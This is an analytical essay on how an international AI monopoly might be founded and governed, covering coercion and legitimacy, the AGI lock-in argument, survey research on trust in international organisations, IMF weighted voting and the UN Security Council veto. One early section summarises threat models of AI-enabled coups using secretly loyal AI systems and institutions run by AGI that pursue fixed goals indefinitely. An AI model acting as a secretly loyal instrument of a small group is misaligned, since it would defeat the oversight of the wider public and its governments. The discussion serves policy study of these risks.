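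East Germany shows how many people it can take to rule without public acceptance. By 1989 its secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, as well as a large network of informers. Yet on 9 October that year, armed police and soldiers let about 70,000 people march through Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

Hurd notes that coercion works especially badly for jobs that need judgement and enthusiasm. It sometimes succeeds even there, as when Stalin got useful aircraft designs from engineers he had imprisoned. But a laboratory whose researchers wanted it to fail would be hard to run, and harder to keep secure.

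This dependence has also helped make governments more acceptable. Hurd observes that many of the governments people now accept began by force, perhaps including every modern liberal democracy. One reason they changed is that rulers needed things such as taxes and soldiers from the people they ruled. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, then had to recall it in 1640 because he could not pay for a war with Scotland. In 1641 he accepted a law requiring Parliament to meet at least every three years. A ruler who needed neither taxes nor soldiers would have felt much less pressure to agree.

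### The lock-in argument

AGI could remove that pressure. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gave the first full statement of how an institution might use AGI to pursue fixed goals for an extremely long time. The argument has three steps, all assuming that AGI exists.

Institutions usually drift from their founders' goals because the founders die and later members read the rules differently. Digital information can last indefinitely without loss if someone keeps copying it and correcting errors, so a detailed record of what the founders wanted could survive unchanged.

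Somebody must also act on those goals, and AGI systems could do the work of the officials and soldiers on whom Hume's emperor depended. Finnveden and colleagues argue that, with enough investment, developers could build an institution out of such systems that would very probably keep pursuing its goals competently and faithfully unless an outside force stopped it or the goals themselves required it to stop.

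Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. According to the paper, it could last for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how this might work for a constitution. Decision-makers would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give it the power to do so. They would store copies of its weights in several places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. The AGIs doing the daily work would learn from experience, which might shift their goals, so the institution could reload the original AGI from time to time to check that the others were still following the constitution's original meaning.

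Keeping several copies of an AGI protects well against accidental damage. Suppose an institution keeps five copies and trusts whatever the majority agree on, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of being damaged between checks. If the damage is independent, the chance that three or more copies are damaged between checks is about one in 100,000. But copying doesn't correct a mistake in the original. If the first AGI misunderstood the constitution, all five copies would misunderstand it in the same way and confirm one another's reading.

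Later writers have examined how people might lose their leverage. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI fills these roles, governments could become less responsive without anyone planning a takeover. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that a small group could deliberately seize power using AI systems that were loyal to it, perhaps secretly. Forethought is not very confident that anyone will lock in a constitution, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

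### What the argument assumes

The second step requires developers to make AGI reliably pursue a chosen goal, even as it learns. They cannot yet do this with current systems. If they built the institution anyway, it might last, but it would pursue goals that nobody had chosen.

The third step matters more for the choice between founding routes because it starts with an agreement among most of the world's powers. It therefore supports the claim that a monopoly could outlive the acceptance it began with, but does not establish that one could begin without acceptance. An actor that imposed a monopoly would need a decisive lead instead.

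If a human leader keeps the power to change the institution's goals, the institution still depends on a person who can change their mind, fall out with colleagues or die. Giving up that power would secure the goals, but the leader would no longer rule. Many people who want power would dislike that, so some of the most durable versions of lock-in may be unattractive to those best placed to create them.

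Those who think a monopoly must be accepted to last can also reply that any project would need people in its early years. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had the legal right to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days. Some employees may have thought the decision was wrong, and others may have worried about a planned sale of their shares. Either way, the board could not run a frontier laboratory without them.

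A young monopoly would likewise need its researchers to stay, its foreign suppliers to keep delivering chipmaking equipment and its rivals not to attack. How long it would need them depends on how soon machines could also mine, build and repair things, since software that can do research does not by itself replace the people who run a power station.

This reply is strong, but it protects fewer people than it may seem to. In its early years, a monopoly would need the cooperation of several thousand specialists and a handful of governments, and it could win many of them over with money. Most of the world's people have nothing the monopoly would need, so their opposition would matter only if it swayed those specialists or governments.

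### Lasting without a right to rule

Even if a monopoly could last by force alone, that would not give it a right to rule. Thomas (2013) separates legal legitimacy from moral and social legitimacy, which roughly match legitimacy in principle and in fact. If the leader pressured others into signing a treaty, an imposed monopoly might be legal and still have no moral claim to obedience.

A monopoly's moral claim to legitimacy is harder to establish if the monopoly is permanent. Buchanan and Keohane require the continuing consent of democracies, and consent continues only if those democracies could withdraw it and doing so would have an effect. A locked-in monopoly that ignored its members could not meet this condition, however generous its founders had been.

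The founders could instead use an AGI to lock in only the members' votes and the procedure for amending the charter, leaving everything else open to change. Weak members would still have to trust an AGI that the strongest member had probably built.

### What raises confidence in an international body

If a monopoly does need acceptance, its founders should know what earns it. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) tested what earns acceptance by surveying about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. They asked people to rate from 0 to 10 their confidence in the UN's work on military conflict, the UN's work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

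One group got only the questions. Six other groups first read a short favourable statement about the organization, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. Because people were assigned to groups at random, any difference in average confidence between the groups was probably due to the statement.

| What the statement was about | Type | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
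| Good effects on democracy within countries | Results | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.460 |
| Open decision-making | Procedure | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Results | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | Results | 0.368 |
| An equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.256 |

All six statements raised confidence. Those about results raised it by an average of 0.43 and those about procedure by 0.38, so neither kind was clearly more important. The largest effect, 0.528, was about the same as the gap in confidence between the Security Council and the IMF among people who read no statement. The statement about an equal say, the feature closest to a voting rule, had the smallest effect.

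The results differed across the three subjects. For the IMF, every statement except the one about an equal say had a measurable effect, while for climate none did. For military conflict, which is closest to what an AI monopoly would deal with, only the statements about openness and good effects on democracy had a measurable effect. A laboratory that had to guard its models from theft would find openness especially hard to offer.

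Dellmuth and colleagues think their experiment probably understates the real effects, because in everyday life people learn about an organization's qualities repeatedly. But they also hear contrary claims. In *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2020), Dellmuth and Tallberg tested messages about five organizations on almost 10,000 people in three countries. Criticism changed opinions more than praise did, and national governments and civil society groups were more persuasive than the organizations themselves. An AI monopoly could therefore run well and still lose public support in a country whose government criticized it.

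In the chapter *Communication about Procedure and Performance* (2023), Dellmuth and Tallberg extended the 2016 experiment to seven organizations, including the European Union and the African Union. Procedure and results again both mattered, and a wider range of qualities mattered for global bodies than for regional ones. Another chapter of the same book, *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, reports an experiment that varied several features of an organization at once. The organization's procedures and results had larger effects than its level of authority or its purpose. This is mildly encouraging for supporters of a monopoly, since it suggests that people can tolerate a powerful body that works well. But no existing international body has anything like the authority of an AI monopoly, so the finding may not apply to one.

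Elite opinion follows a similar pattern. Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg (2021), in *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance*, surveyed 860 people in leading positions between 2017 and 2019. Those who thought an organization was democratic, effective and fair also tended to think it legitimate. Since this was a survey and not an experiment, some respondents may simply have liked an organization and rated everything about it highly.

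Equal votes alone do not satisfy diplomats, and even a veto evidently does little to please them when nothing gets done. In 2022 Diana Panke, Gurur Polat and Franziska Hohlstein published a survey of about 1,000 delegates to about 50 international organizations. Both the Conference on Disarmament and the OECD decide by consensus, so every member can block a decision. Delegates to the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, were much more satisfied with what their negotiations produced than delegates to the Conference, who were rather dissatisfied. The Conference has negotiated no treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996.

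### Fairness compared with sanctions

Confidence helps a monopoly mainly if it leads states to comply. Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024) studied this question in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?* by surveying officials at 35 international organizations in 2021. Each official read about an imaginary organization and judged how far its members would follow its rules. Tokhi and colleagues randomly varied four of the organization's features and converted the 978 answers to a scale from −2 (would not comply) to 2 (would fully comply).

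Economic sanctions raised expected compliance by 0.17, compared with an organization that could only criticise offenders publicly. Letting every member take part in decisions raised it by 0.145, compared with an organization that a few powerful states dominated. These two effects are too close to rank with confidence. Inspections by the organization's own staff added 0.076 compared with relying on members' reports, and using outside experts added 0.06, but neither effect was distinguishable from chance.

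According to these officials, then, a fair procedure is worth about as much as the power to impose economic sanctions. The weak result for inspections is discouraging for an AI treaty, which would rely heavily on them. One explanation is that catching an offender achieves little unless a penalty follows. Inspections might matter more for frontier AI, where each side could refuse to stop training unless it knew the other had stopped.

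All these effects are small, and the four features together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the answers. Only 8.4 percent of the officials invited took part, and they were predicting what states would do, with ordinary organizations in mind. Sanctions might not deter a state that could gain a decisive lead by cheating, and a fair procedure might not win it over.

### Whether the founding itself matters

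None of these experiments varied how an organization was founded. They describe how it makes decisions now and what it achieves, so they cannot show whether people would object to an AI monopoly because a small coalition or a single victor had created it. A direct test would keep the agency's votes and results the same and change only the account of its origin.

Some politicians do object to how an institution was set up. Dellmuth and Tallberg quote Jonas Gahr Støre, then Norway's foreign minister, who in 2010 called the G20, a forum of large economies, "a self-appointed group" without international legitimacy. Norway was not a member, which may partly explain how strongly he objected.

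A laboratory experiment from 2010 gives a better reason to think that founding matters. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman had students play a game in which each could earn more at the others' expense. Groups voted on whether to penalise players who did this, and the computer either followed the vote or ignored it and picked a rule at random. Students cooperated more under a penalty they had chosen than under the same penalty when the computer imposed it. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the chance that groups which vote for penalties are more cooperative anyway. The students had only a few dollars at stake, and governments deciding whether to give up frontier AI would have much more to consider.

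According to psychological research that Tokhi and colleagues review, people who cannot yet judge an authority's results use the fairness of its procedures to decide whether to trust it. This suggests that a monopoly's origins should matter most when outsiders have few results to judge. A new AI monopoly would have none, and secrecy would hide many of those it later achieved, so its founding would be one of the few things outsiders could judge.

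### Polls on who should control AI

Polls give some idea of whom people would trust with AI. The Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate it effectively (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). In the median country, 53 percent trusted the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. A monopoly led by the United States or China, the two countries most capable of founding one, would therefore start without the trust of most people in most of these countries. The European Union was trusted more, but it has no laboratory close to the leading American ones.

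In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64 percent thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it. The institute campaigns for that position, so the poll's wording calls for some caution.

Neither poll asked about a monopoly, but in the Pew survey, 55 percent of people in the median country trusted their own government to regulate AI, slightly more than trusted the European Union. That is awkward for all three founding routes, because under a monopoly most governments would have to leave the most important decisions about AI to a body they did not control.

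## How the IMF weights votes by economic size

Governments' control over an AI monopoly would depend largely on how its charter divided the votes. The IMF, which lends to countries short of foreign currency, is the best-known case of weighted voting. It gives its 191 members votes roughly in proportion to the size of their economies.

### A formula to fit a ranking

American and British officials settled most of the IMF's design before the Bretton Woods conference in July 1944. John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for Britain, preferred a deal between the two governments alone. Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury also held preparatory meetings with other countries, according to the IMF's *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White* (2024). The final design mostly followed White's plan. An IMF (1998) essay attributes this to American economic and political power, not to White's superior intellect.

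In April 1943 White asked a Treasury economist, Raymond Mikesell, for a formula to set each member's quota, which was the amount it would pay in and would also determine its votes. The formula was to use national income, trade, and holdings of gold and dollars, but White had decided beforehand what ranking it should produce. The United States had to get about $2.9 billion, Britain about half of that, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less again. President Roosevelt and his secretary of state had already agreed on this order for the main wartime allies.

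Mikesell spent four days trying dozens of combinations, and later admitted taking some liberties with the income estimates. He still could not make the formula rank China above France, so the Treasury raised China's figure by hand.

At Bretton Woods, White told Mikesell not to reveal the formula behind the American list of quotas. When delegates demanded to know where the list came from, Mikesell talked for twenty minutes without telling them. A Canadian delegate who had promised his support in advance then moved to accept the list. Pierre Mendès France, the head of the French delegation, was furious when he learned that Roosevelt had promised China fourth place.

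Smaller countries won at least one concession on the IMF's rules. The IMF (2015) reported a debate in which the economist Kurt Schuler cited a Mexican suggestion that led to a rule that the Board of Governors needs half the member countries as well as two thirds of the votes. The historian Benn Steil replied that the United States had all the bargaining power, including two thirds of the world's monetary gold. Steil has the better case on the votes themselves, since the Cato Institute's review of the conference transcripts found that many poorer countries asked for larger quotas and didn't get them.

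The Soviet Union got the third-largest quota but never joined. Its quota would have given it about an eighth of the votes, too few to block an amendment by itself.

### Quotas, basic votes and the formula

A member's quota still determines how much it must pay into the IMF and most of its votes. It also helps determine how much the member can borrow, and it sets the member's share of each new issue of special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset worth roughly $1.40 per unit.

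Every member gets one vote for each SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Ethiopia's quota of SDR 300.7 million gives it 3,007 votes, and its 1,452 basic votes bring the total to 4,459. Tuvalu, which has the smallest quota, gets only about 25 votes from it. Basic votes make almost no difference to the United States, which has more than 830,000 votes.

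Basic votes made up about 11 percent of all votes when the IMF began. Each country kept 250 of them while quotas grew, so their share fell to about 2 percent by the 2000s. A reform agreed in 2008 fixed the share at 5.502 percent, so quota increases no longer reduce it.

The current formula also dates from 2008. The IMF calculates each country's share of the world total on four measures and combines them:

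calculated quota share ∝ (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

GDP is weighted 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices between countries. Openness is the value of a country's international payments and receipts. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, as a rough guide to how much it might need to borrow. The exponent of 0.95 slightly favours small economies, since a country that is ten times larger on every measure gets only about 8.9 times the share. The IMF then scales the results to add up to 100 percent.

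These are only calculated shares. Governments negotiate the actual quotas, which can stay far from the formula for decades.

### How 16.5 percent becomes a veto

The IMF takes most decisions by a simple majority of the votes cast. Some decisions, including how it invests its own money, need 70 percent of all votes. The most important, including changes to quotas and amendments to the charter, need 85 percent. Amendments also require the approval of three fifths of the members.

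The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes. If every other country voted for an amendment, they would have 83.5 percent, 1.5 points short of the 85 percent required. To overcome an American veto, the other members' combined votes would have to grow by about 12 percent while the American number stayed the same. But that would require a change in quotas, which the United States can also block.

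The United States is the only member that can by itself block decisions requiring 85 percent of the votes. Other groups could also block these decisions by voting together. The countries of the European Union have about a quarter of the votes, and Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and the five countries that had joined their BRICS group by 2025 have about 17 percent. The United States cannot pass anything alone, and to block a decision at the 70 percent threshold it would need allies with another 13.5 percent.

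An amendment originally needed 80 percent of the vote. In 1978, when the American share had fallen to about 20 percent, the members raised the requirement to 85 percent so that the United States would keep its veto.

### Why formal votes are rare

The IMF's Executive Board, which runs the fund's daily business, seldom votes. Its 25 directors discuss a proposal until the chair judges that it has enough support. The largest members have their own directors, while smaller ones share a director, who must cast all the group's votes as a block. A country's votes can therefore count towards a decision it opposes.

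Members know each other's voting shares, so those likely to lose a vote can avoid a public defeat by settling for small changes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports a 1980 finding by the lawyer Stephen Zamora that efficient agencies with weighted votes were the least democratic but operated with the most consensus. Zamora thought that narrow tasks, objective criteria and expert staff helped these agencies reach consensus. Some of that consensus, though, must come from states that know they would lose a vote.

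Because votes are rare, outsiders can't easily see who objected or what a powerful member kept from reaching the board. The formal rules also omit some of the most important understandings. ThisDay's *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF's Leadership Selection Process* (2026) describes the convention that a European runs the IMF and an American runs the World Bank, which has held since the beginning. In April 2026 the members endorsed an open, merit-based choice of the managing director. According to ThisDay, this could weaken the convention, but the members have not yet chosen anyone under the new wording.

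### Five years to lose a quarter of a point

Quotas have not kept up with changes in the world economy. The quota shares below are close to those in Intelpoint's *The U.S. holds the largest IMF quota at 82.99 billion SDRs*, and the shares of world output are approximate figures for 2025.

| | Share of quotas (%) | Share of world output at market exchange rates (%) | Share of world output at purchasing power parity (%) |
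|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4 | 26 | 15 |
| China | 6.4 | 17 | 20 |
| Germany, France, Britain and Italy | 17.2 | 13 | 9 |
| India | 2.75 | 3.5 | 8 |

China is badly under-represented on either measure, and the four European countries are over-represented. The United States has too many votes by one measure and too few by the other. A fairer distribution would mainly move votes from Europe to Asia, but the United States decides whether this can happen.

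In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double total quotas and shift shares towards fast-growing economies. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) explains that key parts needed acceptance by 113 members with 85 percent of the votes, so American approval was essential. The reform only slightly reduced the American voting share, which an IMF (2010) table put at 16.727 percent before the change and 16.479 percent after, still enough for a veto. Congress nevertheless took five years to approve the reform, which took effect in January 2016. China's voting share then rose from about 3.8 to 6.1 percent.

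The next review ended in 2020 without any increase in quotas. While it was under way, *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019) reported that the Trump administration had signalled that it opposed changing quotas.

In December 2023 the governors tried an easier change, a 50 percent increase in every member's quota. According to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, this leaves voting shares unchanged and preserves the American veto. The increases take effect only once members with 85 percent of total quotas consent, so the United States, with 17.4 percent, can block them. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025). In May 2026 the IMF moved the deadline for consent to 15 November.

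A month before that deadline, the Trump administration was still seeking approval from Congress, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the IMF already had enough resources, and that any later realignment should reflect countries' positions in the world economy and use a new formula.

Talks on that realignment have moved slowly. The Bretton Woods Project (2025), a group critical of the IMF, noted that members had promised possible approaches by June 2025, then postponed the work to 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles. In the resulting *Diriyah Guiding Principles* (IMF, 2026), members agree to develop a new formula, protect the poorest countries' shares, and avoid "excessive change" to any member's share in a single review. This limit on change would slow a reform even if every member accepted it.

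The G-24 (2026), a group of developing countries, welcomed the principles and asked for timely progress. In September the BRICS finance ministers again called for a stronger voice, according to Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026). The Institute for Economic Justice, a South African research group, thinks meaningful reform is unlikely.

The IMF has survived for eighty years, and the United States, its largest funder, is still a member, probably in part because the US has a veto. The veto also lets Congress hold up the other 190 members just by failing to act.

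### Lenders outside the IMF

Members that could not get more votes have set up other lenders. The Bretton Woods Committee describes a disagreement between those who think a larger quota share should reward good conduct and those who think denying countries their due share drives them outside the system.

China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013, while the 2010 reform still needed approval from Congress. The bank opened in Beijing in January 2016. The United States had discouraged its allies from joining, but Britain, Germany, France and Italy joined anyway. Forethought puts Britain's share of the votes at about 3 percent and the Netherlands' at about 1 percent, which suggests that rich countries will accept small shares in a body that another country leads.

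The AIIB also uses weighted voting. China has about 26 percent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 75 percent, so China can veto them, as the United States can at the IMF. The New Development Bank, which the original five BRICS countries founded in 2014, instead gave each founder an equal share.

Frustration over quotas was one motive, but China also had large savings to invest and construction companies looking for work abroad. The new lenders have weakened the IMF's position but have not replaced it. Both banks mainly finance infrastructure, so they compete more with the World Bank than with the IMF. The BRICS countries' emergency fund competes more directly with the IMF, but a member can draw only 30 percent of its allotment without also having an IMF programme.

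The IMF can survive competition, because a country that borrows from China today can still borrow from the IMF next year. But an AI monopoly would end if a dissatisfied member built its own frontier laboratory, the way China built its own bank.

### The case for and against votes that follow money

Supporters of weighted voting argue that governments will not contribute large sums if countries that pay almost nothing can decide how to spend them. A lender that would lose money on a bad loan also has a reason to judge loans carefully. If each member had one vote, those hoping to borrow could outvote the smaller number that pay, and the payers would soon leave or cut their contributions.

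Forethought describes the choice of voting rule as a trade-off between decision costs and exploitation costs, terms it takes from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and exploitation costs are the harm outvoted members suffer. Unanimity protects every member but makes decisions slow. Equal votes with a simple majority make decisions faster, but powerful states may refuse to join. Weighted voting persuades powerful states to join by shifting more of the risk of exploitation onto weaker ones. Forethought also associates weighted voting with lower compliance, which would be a serious problem for an AI monopoly.

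The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, refused to adopt weighted votes. Forethought suggests that this refusal kept the United States from joining. But the Senate had other reasons for not ratifying the treaty, including a wider suspicion of international control over the sea.

Weighted voting has also brought rivals together in ITER, a project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France. Its members include the European Union, the United States, China and Russia. The European Union has about 45 percent of the votes and no other member has much more than 10, but many important decisions must be unanimous. ITER controls nothing that could threaten its members, so they risk little if they are outvoted on other decisions.

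The main objection is that the people who live under the IMF's rules can rarely change them. Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, reports that Ethiopia has 0.09 percent of the votes while it borrows under a four-year reform programme. IMF programmes commonly require governments to cut subsidies, raise taxes or let their currencies fall. The countries with the most votes have seldom borrowed in recent decades, so they set conditions they do not expect to face.

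White designed the system without expecting a large group of permanent borrowers and a few permanent lenders. If every country might either borrow or lend, each has a reason to want terms that are fair to both sides, and unequal votes do less harm. Countries lose that reason once the same ones always borrow and the same ones always lend.

Defenders also exaggerate what the largest members give up. A quota payment is more like a deposit than a gift. The member can count part of it as reserves and earns interest when the IMF lends it out, while borrowers' charges help pay the IMF's running costs. Large members do risk a big borrower not repaying, but that risk alone hardly justifies a permanent veto over the charter.

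### What a contribution-weighted AI monopoly would inherit

The founders of an AI monopoly would have to decide what counts as a contribution. Weighting chips and existing models would favour the United States, while weighting electricity or engineers would help China. Since no measure is neutral, the founders would probably do what White did and choose the shares first. Keeping the method secret would add to the resentment, but publishing it would let every government work out which weights would suit it better.

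The voting shares could also become outdated much faster than the IMF's. Suppose a member supplies 6 percent of the monopoly's computing power at first and doubles its supply every year, while everyone else's stays the same. After three years it supplies about a third of the total. Under a charter with five-yearly reviews, it would still have 6 percent of the votes, and it might have to wait several more years for another country's legislature to approve an increase. That member would have a grievance and the means to build its own frontier AI.

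The monopoly could avoid that delay by automatically recalculating votes each year from actual contributions, without asking anyone to ratify the result. But if the leading country was growing fastest, it would gain votes every year until it could pass decisions alone. A cap on any one member's share, like the 40 percent limit that Intelsat adopted in 1973, would prevent this, provided the leader could not later vote to remove the cap.

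A successful monopoly might also stop needing its members' contributions, because it could soon earn far more from its AI systems than they had ever paid in. Votes based on the original payments would then keep rewarding countries for having been rich at the founding.

The IMF made these problems worse by using one quota for payments, borrowing and votes. Mikesell later thought it could have set three separate quotas, each with its own formula. An AI monopoly could likewise charge members according to their wealth, provide access to its models according to population, and give more votes to those who bore the risks. The largest contributors would object, but they would at least have to defend their votes separately from their payments.

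The IMF's rule that three fifths of members must approve any amendment to its charter would also be worth copying. Any 77 of the 191 members can block an amendment, however small their economies. An AI monopoly could apply the same double test, by number of members and by weighted votes, to the decisions that outsiders fear most, such as military use of its systems or a change in whose instructions they follow. The test would not let weak states start anything, but it would prevent a few rich members from making those decisions alone.

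## How the UN Security Council gives the great powers a veto

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, send peacekeepers and authorise the use of force. The UN Charter names five permanent members, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, and gives each a veto whatever its size or contribution. The American veto at the IMF, by contrast, would disappear if the American share of the votes fell to 15 percent.

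### Drafting by a few governments

American and British officials did most of the drafting. Leo Pasvolsky of the US State Department began planning a world organisation in 1939. A special subcommittee later met 45 times in nine months and gave President Roosevelt a preliminary draft in March 1943. By the end of that year, the American plan included an assembly of all members and a small council in which the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China would each have a veto. *Research note on the UN Charter*, by Van der Merwe and Hadshar, reports that British officials contributed more than American accounts suggest. The British let the Americans take the credit so that American voters would support the plan.

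The four governments agreed on most of the structure at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, between August and October 1944. They disagreed about whether a great power should be able to veto a decision about its own disputes. The Americans, British and Chinese thought it should abstain. Andrei Gromyko, who would later reject the Baruch Plan, insisted on a veto without exceptions.

*The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2023) shows that all four governments wanted a veto, though popular accounts often blame Stalin for it. They disagreed mainly about whether a member should have to abstain from votes on its own disputes. The Soviet Union expected to have few friends on the Council, and Stalin resented its expulsion from the League of Nations for invading Finland. But Roosevelt also began to worry that the Council might take up a quarrel between the United States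 and Mexico and the Americans would be unable to vote.

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin reached a compromise at Yalta in February 1945. A country involved in a dispute would abstain when the Council voted on settling it peacefully, but a permanent member could still veto sanctions or force against itself.

Smaller states first had a chance to change the plan at the San Francisco conference, which opened on 25 April. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, accepted a veto over the use of force, because the great powers would do most of the fighting, but objected to a veto over attempts to settle disputes by talking. His amendment needed a two-thirds majority and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. In a cable home, *Evatt to Chifley* (1945), he noted that Belgium, Canada and India had abstained after declaring support for Australia's general position. He had predicted that most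 countries would yield "under great pressure" and hope for improvement later.

The Americans made little effort to hide the pressure. Senator Tom Connally told the delegates that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped up his copy of the draft. He also said the United States could simply form an alliance with Britain and Russia. In June the veto passed in committee by 30 votes to two, with Colombia and Cuba opposed and 15 countries abstaining.

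### What the smaller states received

The smaller states did secure the right to have the Council discuss a problem even if a permanent member objects. On 1 June the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, claimed a veto over discussion too. Harry Hopkins, President Truman's envoy in Moscow, raised this with Stalin five days later. Stalin called the matter insignificant and gave way.

They also received a promise to reconsider the Charter. John Foster Dulles, a member of the American delegation, later acknowledged that this promise had been necessary to win acceptance of the Charter, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *Momentum Finally to Change the UN Charter*. Under Article 109, if no review conference had met within ten years, the General Assembly would have to consider calling one. The permanent members could not veto the conference itself, but all five would have to ratify any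 changes it proposed. This made the promise weak, because the countries that benefited from the Charter could reject every change. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold the conference "at an appropriate time", but it has never set a date.

Smaller states had good reasons to sign anyway. The League had failed without the United States, and a UN with a veto was more useful to them than an alliance of great powers in which they had no seat. Fifty countries signed the Charter on 26 June 1945. It took effect on 24 October, after the five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories ratified it.

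The UN's founding therefore resembled both a small coalition and general consent, because a few countries drafted the terms and many ratified them. Membership was also fairly voluntary, judging by Switzerland, which prospered outside the UN. Swiss voters rejected membership in 1986 and approved it only in 2002. They could wait because the UN controlled little that Switzerland needed. An AI monopoly that controlled chips and powerful models could follow the same procedure, but a country that refused to join would lose much more.

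### Why there are five vetoes

Van der Merwe and Hadshar think some kind of veto was nearly inevitable. Without one, the US Senate would probably have rejected the Charter, as it had rejected the League, and Stalin would have refused to join an organisation where his rivals could outvote him. James puts more weight on chance, but agrees that the UN could not have existed without vetoes for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain.

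China and France owed the other two seats more to diplomacy. The United States wanted China as a counterweight in Asia, and Britain wanted France as another European power with colonies to defend. France signalled before the conference that it would not take a permanent seat, but changed its mind after American officials pressed it to accept and its own diplomats saw that a veto could stop the Council from meddling in French affairs. Roosevelt had also considered Brazil, and Stalin would have preferred only two permanent members.

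France has had a veto for more than eighty years because of a choice made in a few months, while India, the world's most populous country, has none. The founders of an AI monopoly might likewise solve a short-lived problem by giving a country a permanent privilege.

### Nine votes and no objection

The Council now has 15 members, ten of which the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. A decision needs nine votes, with no permanent member voting against it. On procedural matters, such as the agenda, any nine votes are enough. All UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, but the Assembly can generally only make recommendations on peace and security. To amend the Charter, two thirds of the Assembly must vote for the change, and two thirds of UN members, including the Council's five permanent members, must then ratify it.

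The Charter requires the permanent members' "concurring votes", but in practice a member that abstains or stays away does not block a decision. In 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council because the Nationalist government in Taiwan still held China's seat, so it was not there to veto the Council's response when North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June. The Council condemned the attack the same day and recommended military help for the South two days later. The Soviet delegate returned in August.

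Security Council members have often not followed the Yalta compromise, under which they should abstain from votes on their own disputes. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) cites eight cases between 1946 and 1951 in which members abstained, and 16 between 1952 and 1990 in which they didn't. Russia vetoed resolutions on its own actions in Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, although several governments argued that the rule required it to abstain. The Charter doesn't define a "dispute", and the other permanent members have little reason to enforce a rule that could also stop them from voting. If an AI monopoly's rules required its host country to abstain from votes on the host's own conduct, an independent court or official would need to enforce them.

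### The League's unanimity rule

The League of Nations, which had 58 members at its peak, gave nearly all of them a veto because, with some exceptions, its Council and Assembly needed the agreement of every member present. The UN's founders kept the veto only for the countries whose participation they thought essential. They also brought in the United States, which had never joined the League, so an aggressor under League sanctions could still trade with the world's largest economy.

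But a veto did not keep all the great powers in the League. Japan, Germany and Italy left despite having permanent seats on its Council. Japan and Italy left after the League acted against them under exceptions to its unanimity rule. In 1933 it condemned Japan's conquest of Manchuria, and in 1935 it imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia. These two departures support the case for the UN's stronger veto. Germany's departure is weaker evidence, since Germany had not faced League sanctions when it left in 1933. Hitler wanted to rearm, and a better voting rule would hardly have changed that.

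The UN also made it impossible to repeat the Soviet Union's expulsion from the League of Nations. The General Assembly can expel a member only if the Security Council recommends it, so a permanent member can veto its own removal.

### Eighty years of vetoes

The table adds the vetoes of September and October 2026 to the count in *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), which runs to April.

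| Permanent member | Vetoes since 1946 | Vetoes since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 158 | 44 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
| Britain | 30 | 0 |
| China | 23 | 20 |
| France | 18 | 0 |

The United States did not need a veto at first because most UN members supported it. The Soviet Union was usually outnumbered and used its veto often. It vetoed membership applications 51 times, partly to bargain for the admission of its own allies. As former colonies joined, the balance changed, and the United States cast its first veto in March 1970. Since then it has used the veto more than any other member, most often to protect Israel.

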